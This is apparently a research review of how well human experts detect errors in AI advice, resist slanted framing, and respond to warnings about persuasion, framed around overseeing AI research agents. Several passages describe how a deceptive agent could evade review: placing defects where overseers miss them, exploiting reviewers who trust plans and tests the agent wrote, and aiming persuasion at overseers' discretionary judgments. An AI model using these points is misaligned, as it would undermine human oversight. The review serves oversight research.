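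The benefit of expertise is less consistent across a wider set of studies. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals, each with at least 30 participants. Of the eleven studies that examined whether experts follow AI advice less than non-experts, four found that they do and seven found no clear relationship. Four of the five studies that measured attitudes found that experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful. Experts therefore seem to express more distrust of AI than they act on.

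The inconsistency probably comes partly from how the studies defined an expert. Some used years of experience and others used level of training, so a hospital doctor could be an expert in one study and a non-expert in another. Overall agreement with an AI is also a poor measure of skill, because a general suspicion of AI would lower agreement too. The most useful evidence for oversight is how often experts follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies on this point, and both found that experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts.

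Distrust of machines in particular may not protect professionals much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how people take advice when they are unsure.

### Learning from results

Some of the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments resisted a bad adviser better because they learned whether each answer was correct. Professionals often get weaker evidence, such as whether a patient recovered. Patients can recover after a bad decision or fail to recover after a good one.

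*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as much less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

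The classification had no bearing on whether the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70% and 20%, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

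The physicians' own treatment decisions had helped hide the AI's error. At those rates of treatment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with only about 48% of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recoveries among only the treated patients in each group.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing. This time, 70 per cent of patients in each group recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero for both groups. Physicians rated it at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. They had again given the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, and so had seen about twice as many of them take it and recover. They seem to have counted these apparent successes without considering how many patients recovered untreated.

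Vinas and colleagues had run almost the same task a year earlier with anonymous internet users and found the same pattern. The comparison is one of the few direct checks on whether a lay result carries over to professionals, and here it did. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on how they treated patients. Similarly, the students who told Jones and colleagues that their assistant was unreliable often went on to take its advice.

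Using an invented disease kept prior knowledge from affecting the results, but it also removed physicians' main advantage over lay participants. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been reasonable for people who knew nothing else about the disease, though they argue that the ratings of the drug should still have followed the evidence. The physicians also did not know whether anyone had tested the AI, and may have assumed that someone had. The experiments therefore suggest that medical training brings no general skill at learning from uncertain outcomes, but they do not show how the same doctors would do with a disease they treat every week.

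### Rejecting good advice

Professionals also make the opposite error. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 endoscopists who watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists judged whether each video showed abnormal growth, once with an AI system and once without.

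By the study's counts, the AI was right in about 85% of 1,034 decisions. The endoscopists were right in 69% without the AI and 74% with it, so they would have done better by following it every time. In 16% of decisions, they gave a wrong diagnosis even though the AI's was right.

Four of the endoscopists were experts in the condition. The table shows how often each group changed its diagnosis in the two situations where the AI could make a difference.

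| Endoscopists | Changed from wrong to right when the AI was right | Changed from right to wrong when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts (18) | 70 of 183 (38%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Experts (4) | 16 of 57 (28%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The experts accepted good corrections less often than the non-experts did, and abandoned right answers after wrong advice about equally often. With the AI's help, they were no more accurate than the non-experts. With four experts and 18 decisions in the smallest group, a larger study could easily find something different. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert who often overrules an AI does so in the right cases.

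Confidence may be part of the explanation, since the experts were more confident than the non-experts whether or not they were right. In interviews afterwards, endoscopists often could give no reason for disregarding the AI except that its answer "did not feel right".

The same problem may explain some other disappointing results. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The investigators suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this. Jackson and colleagues also cite AI systems in hospitals that made no difference to patients because clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgment.

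### Programmers reviewing agents' work

An overseer of an AI research agent would spend more time on code and test results than on scans. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this kind of review with 36 people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic Python skills. An AI agent wrote the code for six short tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automated check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

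Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Those who rated themselves as beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. But the pattern resembles the mammography results, where the most skilled people did better but still missed many errors.

Participants who often used AI agents were no better at finding defects than those who rarely did, so knowing how to program seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI. This fits the medical studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, in which clinicians who knew more about AI performed either the same or worse. For employers choosing overseers, skill in the subject under review may matter more than experience with AI tools.

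Most of the failures occurred despite some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, but many of these extra efforts could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not realise what it meant.

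Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An employer could record review times more easily than it could judge the reviews, although a review might take longer because the reviewer found a problem, rather than the extra time helping to find it.

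After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had passed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks addressed the actual requirements, and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may account for some of this improvement, but the feedback was also much easier to use than the recoveries in the drug experiment, because participants could see plainly which programs were wrong.

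Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the researchers treat it as suggestive. If the pattern holds, someone overseeing a system that is usually right would have plenty of time to relax between errors.

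The participants were doing short exercises with little at stake, and some said they would check more carefully if the work were important. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied real work in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewing 17 developers, nearly all of whom used AI agents several times a week in their jobs. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

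Most of these developers put effort into the start and end of a task. They wrote standing instructions for the agent, agreed a plan with it, split the work into small pieces and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most only skimmed its reasoning, if they looked at it at all. This was fairly reasonable for small tasks, since the agent finished quickly and the developer could inspect the result. But Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that quick scans let subtle errors through when tasks are long and complex.

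Developers also found it hard to review the finished code. There was a lot of it, they understood it less well than code they had written themselves, and they had to reread it after every correction because the agent might have changed something else. Some still read every line of code that would join a larger system, while others let agents build prototypes with little supervision.

To keep up, developers relied on shortcuts. They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts save time when an agent's mistakes are unintentional, but they would be dangerous with a deceptive agent, because the agent helps draft the plan and often writes the tests. One developer had already noticed that agents' explanations of their own actions were wrong about a tenth of the time, and that the wrong explanations sounded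 as confident as the right ones.

### Errors without an adversary

In nearly all of these studies, the advice was wrong but not designed to persuade. The radiologists saw a suggested category, the radiographers saw a heatmap and a diagnosis, and the physicians in the drug experiments saw a two-word label. Such advice is closer to the one-line message in Jones and colleagues' experiments than to a conversation, and the one-line message overturned far fewer correct answers than a conversation did. Professionals who follow a bare suggestion might therefore follow an argument optimised to persuade more often.

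There is some evidence that the way an AI presents its advice affects how clinicians respond to it. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, wrong advice did more damage when the AI explained it than when it gave no explanation. Another found that clinicians agreed more with a system that told them what to do than with the same kind of system that only supplied information. None of these systems was trained to win agreement.

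The participants also had not been told that the system might try to deceive them, although the physicians in Pakistan had learned that language models make mistakes and the Python programmers knew that the automated check was incomplete. Someone who expected deception might read the same recommendation much more critically, but might also reject more good advice, as the Barrett's experts did without any such warning.

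Researchers also chose where to put the errors, or left them where the AI happened to make them, whereas an adversary could put them where its overseer was least likely to look. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed an average of 39% of the silent defects, but the rate ranged from 75% in the easiest task to 8% in the hardest. If an agent could predict which defects people miss, its overseer would fix far fewer than the average suggests.

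## Do experts in judgment resist slanted framing when told to guard against it?

Experiments suggest that philosophers and judges mostly lack a general resistance to slanted presentation, even though they weigh arguments for a living and should be among the most likely to learn it. The order and wording of moral puzzles sway philosophers about as much as they sway other academics, even when participants are asked to consider other wordings. Judges resist some influences but not others, and they seem to do best on questions they settle by a familiar routine.

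Philosophers have debated whether lay results carry over to experts. After experiments showed that irrelevant details changed laypeople's verdicts on philosophical cases, some philosophers replied that their training protected them. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, this "expertise defense" left the experimenters with the burden of proof but was easy to test, because they could give philosophers the same cases.

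### Philosophers and moral puzzles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral puzzles, including the trolley problem, to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In the Switch version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push version, the only way to save the five is to push a person into its path. All three groups judged the cases differently depending on which they read first, and the effect was about as large among philosophers as among the others.

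The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. It would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Among philosophers who read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first.

Three years later, the same researchers looked for conditions under which expertise would help. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics. Everyone judged Switch and one other trolley case, either Push or Drop, in which a lever drops the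 person into the boxcar's path.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the rest.

Neither reflection nor a philosophy degree reduced the effect of order. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a Cohen's d of 0.62. Among ethics professors, 26% rated the two cases as morally equal when they read Switch first and 56% did when they read it second, compared with 42% and 52% of other philosophers. Only 99 ethics professors were included in this comparison, so their larger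 shift may be due to chance, but there is no sign that specialising in ethics protected them.

The same participants also answered a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease is set to kill 800 people, and participants must choose between two programmes. One will certainly save 200 people, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read how many people would be saved and half read how many would die, but the facts were the same. The table combines this problem with a similar one about a nuclear meltdown.

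| Participants | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 |
| Other graduates | 43% | 83% | 40 |

Most of the philosophers (62%) said they already knew about framing effects of this kind, and 13% claimed expertise in them. Neither group was less affected than the rest. People can evidently know that a bias exists without noticing when it affects them, even in a textbook example.

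Participants then answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and their choices were closer to an even split. Seeing a similar case described the other way changed their answers, although being asked to imagine other descriptions had not. People may have wanted to be consistent with their previous answer, so the change isn't necessarily an improvement in judgment, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman count it as another order effect.

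Other experiments on experts mostly had similar results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one in which American intelligence analysts were more prone to the framing effect in the disease problem than college students were. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, measured philosophical expertise with a validated test rather than self-report, and found that even people with demonstrated knowledge of the free will debate gave answers that varied with how extraverted they were. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists on five biases and found that some of the biases affected them too, but that in some cases they had a small advantage over laypeople.

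Experts may be biased in a different direction from laypeople. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) compared judgments about what the participant should do with judgments about what somebody else should do in the same situation. The two judgments differed by similar amounts among philosophers and non-philosophers, but in opposite directions. Someone who had measured only the lay participants would therefore have predicted the right size for the philosophers' bias but the wrong direction.

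### Is framing a fair test?

The psychologist David Mandel argues that people in the disease problem may be responding sensibly to what they read. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 people will die" can mean that at least 600 will. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first wording than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know the numbers are meant exactly, so the framing effect should have been smaller among them. They add that, if Mandel were right, the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem as on the first, and it didn't.

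A more serious limitation is that these puzzles have no clearly right answer. Both disease programmes save 200 people on average, so neither choice is a mistake, and a small nudge may be enough to decide between them. The trolley results fit this explanation. Ratings of Switch, which were near the middle of the scale, moved by a full point depending on the order, while ratings of Push, which most people thought wrong, moved by only 0.3. Experts may therefore be much steadier when one answer is plainly better. But an adversary would have no reason to target plain cases, and an overseer's hardest decisions are likely to be borderline.

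Framing also differs from argument in that an argument has premises an expert can check. A philosopher who barely notices the wording of a puzzle might still spot a fallacy at once. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence of this kind of skill, including a study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than schoolteachers and other groups did. We therefore can't infer much from the results on philosophers about whether they would accept a bad argument. The results do show that someone who controls the order and wording of a case, as a persuader does when it writes its own reports, can influence experts without making an argument.

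The instruction to reflect was also mild. It did not mention that anyone might have chosen the wording to sway the reader, and the 15-second delay was very short compared with the hours Christiano imagines for his overseer.

### Judges and inadmissible evidence

Judges often receive a much more explicit instruction, because the law of evidence requires them to ignore certain facts. A judge sitting without a jury may have to read a document, rule it inadmissible and then decide the case as if they had never seen it. Temple Law's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a review of experiments which concluded that judges' instructions do not effectively stop jurors from using inadmissible evidence, although the remaining effect is small. Many courts have assumed that judges are better than jurors at ignoring such evidence.

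Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested this on 265 sitting American judges at five training conferences. Each judge read and decided several short cases. Some judges received only the admissible facts of a case, and others also received information they had to disregard. The last column of the table leaves out judges who ruled that they could use the information.

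| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49% | 20% |
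| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts revealed under a cooperation deal | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a search | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession obtained illegally | Convicted of robbery | 18% | 21% |

The first six rows show judges being swayed, though the difference for the old fraud conviction could be due to chance. A few very large awards inflate the averages for the settlement demands. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one. These effects are still large, given that the judges had just read that the demands were inadmissible. More experienced judges were not detectably better at ignoring any of the information.

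In the last two rows, the judges seem to have succeeded. They were almost as likely to reject the search after learning that it turned up ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon. They also acquitted most defendants whose confessions included details only the robber could have known. These results are uncertain because the samples were small. If knowing the outcome of the search had raised approval by 20 percentage points, Wistrich and colleagues would have had only about a 57% chance of detecting it.

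Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the judges might have known the confession was influencing them and demanded stronger evidence before convicting. If so, their general suspicion was about strong enough to cancel the bias. This works when a judge knows which way the forbidden information biases them and roughly how much, but a judge who guesses wrong will overcorrect or undercorrect.

Some judges doubted that they could disregard what they had read. Several who saw the private conversation with the lawyer wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one added a checkbox for that answer and ticked it. To address this doubt, Wistrich and colleagues recommend dividing the work, so that one judge handles settlement talks and evidence disputes while another, who never sees the excluded material, decides the case.

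However, judges who fail to disregard information have not necessarily been fooled. Much of the excluded material was true and relevant. The plaintiff in the contract dispute had admitted to his lawyer that he never asked for the film credit he was suing over, so the judges who ruled against him probably got the facts right. The law excludes such conversations so that clients will speak freely to their lawyers, even though this sometimes makes rulings less accurate. The experiment therefore measured how well judges could keep something they knew from influencing them, rather than how well they could tell good evidence from bad.

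### Statutes and political sympathies

The best evidence that professional training protects judgment comes from Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*. They gave two legal problems to 253 state judges, 800 members of the public, more than 200 lawyers and at least 250 law students. Each problem depended on the meaning of an ambiguous statute, and each had two versions that were legally identical but likely to arouse different sympathies.

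In one problem, the question was whether defendants who had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve had deposited junk or debris. In one version, the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. In the other, they were construction workers building a border fence. In the second problem, a police officer had told a family counselling centre that a job applicant was secretly an activist from the other side of the abortion debate. Some participants read that the centre opposed abortion, and others that it supported abortion rights.

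Kahan and colleagues also measured participants' values with a short questionnaire about equality and the role of government. Among members of the public classed as hierarchical individualists, 77% said the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% said so of the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The table combines the two problems and shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when doing so suited their values.

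| Group | Effect of values (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

Judges and lawyers mostly agreed with their colleagues about what each statute meant, whatever their values. The judges' results were about 20 times as likely if they had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias, but only about three times as likely as if they had a 5-point bias, so a small bias remains possible. The estimate for lawyers is less certain, and their results were only about twice as likely with no bias as with a 10-point bias.

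Kahan and colleagues explain the result with an idea from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who thought that training and experience give lawyers a "situation sense". They learn to recognise the type of case in front of them, which directs their attention to the legally relevant facts and away from the rest. Law students have only part of this training, which would explain why their result fell between those of the lawyers and the public.

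On this account, the protection should disappear outside legal work. Kahan and colleagues asked all participants to rate the risks of things like global warming and legal marijuana, and the judges and lawyers divided along the same cultural lines as the public. They conclude that legal training protects people only when they reason about law.

This conclusion is less secure for questions outside law. In the legal problems, the researchers varied an irrelevant detail and checked whether people's answers changed with it. In the risk questions, they varied nothing and found only that people with different values gave different answers. Biased reasoning could explain that pattern, but so could differences in what those people had read or which sources they trusted. A closer comparison would give judges a non-legal problem and vary an irrelevant detail in it.

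### Economists paying a conference fee

In *Are experimental economists prone to framing effects?* (2009), Simon Gächter and colleagues tested economists on a real decision, when to register for a conference. Some read that the lower fee was a discount for registering early, and others read that the higher fee was a penalty for registering late. The fees and the deadline were the same for both groups. Among PhD students, 93% of those who read about a penalty registered early, compared with 67% of those who read about a discount. The wording had no detectable effect on more senior economists.

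These people studied framing effects professionally, and the senior ones had also paid many conference fees, so they had practice in this kind of decision. However, they may have cared less about the money. If a university grant was paying, neither a discount nor a penalty would matter much, so the wording would have little effect. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of practised judgment from that of indifference to the money.

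### Forecasters who did not move

Skilled forecasters have faced real arguments for much longer than any of the participants above. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. Over several months, they estimated the chances of various catastrophes and discussed them in teams, with incentives to write persuasive explanations of their forecasts. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports that the discussions hardly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists on the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. At the end, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38% and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

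The institute then arranged a more structured attempt, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. The median probability given to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group.

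Both groups knew that the other side wanted to change their minds, and both resisted its arguments. But their estimates, 20% and 0.12%, differed by a factor of more than 160, so at least one group resisted arguments that should have moved it a long way. A measure based only on how far people moved would have rated both groups equally well.

It can still be reasonable for participants to keep their views, since most had probably heard the main arguments before, and hearing them again is not new evidence. The institute also chose people for the second project because they disagreed, so it may have selected those with the most settled opinions. Their reluctance to change their minds might therefore reflect how the institute chose them more than their forecasting skill.

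The tournament asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected 2035 and the median specialist 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This shows that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar ones, though it doesn't settle who is right about extinction. Superforecasters earn their name on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where they can learn from their mistakes, and nobody has had that kind of practice with events in 2100.

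### Does practice explain the pattern?

Across these studies, experts seem to resist an irrelevant influence when they have a practised procedure for the case. Judges have one for interpreting an ambiguous statute. They may also have rules of thumb about searches, and Wistrich and colleagues suggest that some judges refuse to approve a search when the only grounds are that an officer thought he smelled drugs. A judge who applies such a rule doesn't need to estimate how likely the search was to succeed, so knowing that it succeeded should have little effect on the ruling. Judges have no comparable procedure for setting damages for a lost arm, and the settlement demands changed those awards substantially.

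The sentencing case allows a closer test because it included both a decision governed by rules and one left to the judges' discretion. The defendant had admitted to the prosecution that he had helped make drugs in a way that endangered a 15-year-old, after it promised not to use the information against him. The prosecution then asked for a longer sentencing range on those grounds. Thirteen of the 15 judges who saw the admission refused, as the rules required. They were then free to choose any sentence within the ordinary range of 78 to 97 months, and only six of the thirteen chose the minimum. Among the judges who had not seen the admission, all who stayed within the range chose the minimum. The admission therefore affected the discretionary choice of sentence even among judges who had followed the rule against using it to raise the range.

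Other results fit less well. Judges managed to disregard the illegal confession in the robbery case but not the sexual history in the sexual assault case. Both cases asked them to exclude some evidence and reach a verdict on the rest, and it is hard to name a procedure that they had for only one of them. Wistrich and colleagues suggest instead that judges are more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision. The confession favoured a conviction, which the defendant could appeal, while the sexual history favoured an acquittal, which the prosecution normally can't appeal.

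If this explanation is right, the prospect of appeal must have formed habits that judges carry into hypothetical cases, because nobody was going to review an anonymous questionnaire. It would also explain the results on statutes, since higher courts readily correct a trial judge's reading of the law. Wistrich and colleagues say they would need more data to be confident of this explanation. The effects of practice and review are also hard to separate, because courts develop standard procedures for the questions that come up on appeal most often.

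Philosophers provide a harder test, because they do practise on trolley cases. But they have no agreed method for resolving these cases, and they never find out later who was right. Having a method may not be enough either. The obvious method for the disease problem is to multiply the number of people by the probability, which shows that the two programmes have the same expected outcome. Philosophers can all do this, but many seem either not to have thought the problem called for it, or to have done it and then let the wording decide between the programmes.

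Research described in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* counts more directly against the idea that practice protects people from bias. Philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing associations of a word that didn't fit its context, a skill they use constantly. But they were no less prone to the bias this skill seemed most likely to prevent, in which a word's most familiar sense affects how people understand a sentence even when that sense doesn't apply.

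A practised procedure therefore seems to help but not to be enough by itself. The case for it rests mostly on sorting results after the fact, when it is easy to say that judges have a procedure wherever they did well. A proper test would decide in advance which questions have an established routine, then give the same experts matched questions with and without one. The mammography results give some support, since experience made radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, though they were still quite susceptible.

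The sentencing case may be the most useful warning for an overseer. An overseer approving an AI's research could use a checklist to establish whether the tests ran and whether the data are real, but would still have to judge whether the remaining doubts are serious enough to delay approval. Persuasion by the AI would be most likely to win approval if it focused on that judgment.

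## What does a warning do?

Telling people that an AI intends to persuade them makes its arguments less effective. In recent experiments, such warnings reduced the average change in opinion by roughly a quarter to a half. But nobody has shown that warned people get better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Notices that reveal only that an AI wrote a message, or that its style suits the reader, have had little effect.

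Nobody had warned the philosophers and judges in the earlier experiments that someone might be trying to sway them, but an overseer would know that a report's author might be.

### How a warning might work

One explanation is that a warning gives people a reason to prepare. Someone who learns what position they are about to hear can think of objections to it and reasons for their own view before the message arrives. Another explanation is what psychologists call reactance. People resent being pushed, so they may hold to their view without considering the arguments.

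In 1977 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested whether preparation was responsible. They warned college students that an expert would argue for compulsory exams in the final year, and asked them to write down their thoughts while they waited for the message. According to Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed* (2003), people who receive such warnings start arguing against the message before they hear it. In both of Petty and Cacioppo's experiments, the warned students ended up further from the expert's position than students who had received neither the warning nor the message (d of about −0.75). Writing down their thoughts may have strengthened the effect, because warnings generally had less effect when people had no such task.

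A warning may increase resistance by letting people prepare objections, which takes time, or by making them resent the attempt to persuade them, which can happen immediately. To separate the two, Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, warned people either ten minutes before a message or just before it. A warning that the speaker intended to persuade them increased resistance with or without the delay. A warning that gave only the speaker's topic and position increased resistance only with the delay, which suggests that people were using the time to think of objections.

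Wood and Quinn found less support for resentment as an explanation for why warnings work when they compared experiments. Warnings of intent worked about as well as warnings that gave only the topic and position, even though warnings of intent should provoke the most resentment. In three experiments where participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the warning had no detectable effect. These results suggest that resistance usually depends on thinking about the issue, although few of the original researchers had measured participants' motives. They also suggest that an overseer who reads a warning and then works through a queue of unrelated approvals may benefit little from the warning.

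A warning could also help by prompting people to use what they already know about persuasion. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argue that people learn over time what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them, and that consumers draw on this knowledge when they judge a product and the company selling it. For example, a reader may take twenty-five facts in a row for thorough research, then learn that the writer was trying to win and start to wonder which facts are missing. However, most people's knowledge of persuasion comes from salespeople, advertisers and politicians, and may not cover the tactics of an AI system writing about its own research.

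### Results before and after the message

Wood and Quinn ran two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many experiments. One covered attitudes measured between the warning and the message, and the other covered those measured after the message. In the table, a positive d means the warned group was closer to the message's position than the comparison group was, and a negative d means it was further away.

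| Comparison | Experiments | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message: warned people and unwarned people | 20 | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| After the message: warned people and unwarned people | 17 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.28 |
| The same, on topics with personal consequences | 6 | −0.92 | −1.22 to −0.63 |
| The same, on topics with little personal relevance | 6 | −0.01 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
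| Warned people after the message and people who received neither warning nor message | 7 | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.37 |

The main result is the −0.38, and 16 of the 17 experiments found an effect in the same direction. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of the unwarned group.

The 0.21 is closer to what an employer would want to know, because it estimates how much persuasion remains after a warning. Wood and Quinn conclude that warnings weaken a message without cancelling it. But the interval in the table describes only those seven experiments, whose results differed a lot. When Wood and Quinn allowed for these differences to generalize beyond the seven experiments, the interval widened to between −0.15 and 0.61, so warned people may, on average, have moved noticeably or not at all.

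The difference between important and unimportant topics is also less certain than it looks. The −0.92 average comes from six small experiments, with 10 to 22 people per group and results ranging from −0.17 to −2.70. The two largest effects came from the same research team, and leaving them out would shrink the average to roughly −0.6. Among experiments that did not deliberately vary the topic's importance, the averages were −0.37 for important topics and −0.23 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Warnings probably do work better on important topics, but they may not be as useless on less important ones as the −0.01 average implies.

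The warning alone moved people towards the view they were about to hear, even before the message arrived. Wood and Quinn think people who expected to be persuaded shifted early to avoid feeling gullible later. This would explain why the shift was large when people expected an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected someone like themselves (−0.04). The shift also disappeared when experimenters said the message had been cancelled. On topics with personal consequences, people moved away from the coming message instead.

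### Which of these people does an overseer resemble?

An overseer normally decides after reading the system's case, so the relevant results are those measured after the message. The decision also has consequences for the overseer, as a new exam does for students who are told it will apply to them. Those students resisted more than students who were told the exam would begin years after they left.

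However, all the experiments in the main comparisons used messages that contradicted what participants already believed. An overseer reading about an unfamiliar result may have no opinion to defend, in which case they can still look for flaws but can't rehearse reasons for their own view. An overseer who does have an opinion might defend it more stubbornly after a warning, even when the AI is right.

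The warnings in these experiments also came no more than 15 minutes before the message. An overseer might have heard the warning at a training session months earlier, or might see it so often that they stop reading it. Most of what overseers review is written, and warnings reduced the effect of written messages less (−0.29) than that of audio or video messages (−0.59). Wood and Quinn put little weight on this last difference because they found no consistent pattern in how the form of presentation mattered.

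The early shift towards an expert could matter if an employer asks overseers to record their own opinion before they read the AI's argument. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' experiment did this, and it may have protected their judgment. But overseers who already know the system's answer, and consider the system more expert than themselves, might lean towards that answer from the start. Recording their opinion before they learn the system's answer would avoid this.

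### A short warning about AI

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about language models in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans recruited online. Participants gave their opinion, exchanged at least three rounds of messages with a model instructed to change it, and then gave their opinion again. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

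The first experiment, with 1,992 people, was about building more housing. GPT-4.1 argued using either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of five answers, including a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. The warning reduced the shift in this average by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% CI 0.7 to 2.9).

In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The same warning reduced movement by 3.2 points, though the interval just included zero. Another group read the warning and also learned which side the AI was told to take. Their movement fell by 3.5 points, so naming the side had no detectable additional effect. The side may have become obvious within a message or two. The estimates are too rough to rule out a benefit of a few points.

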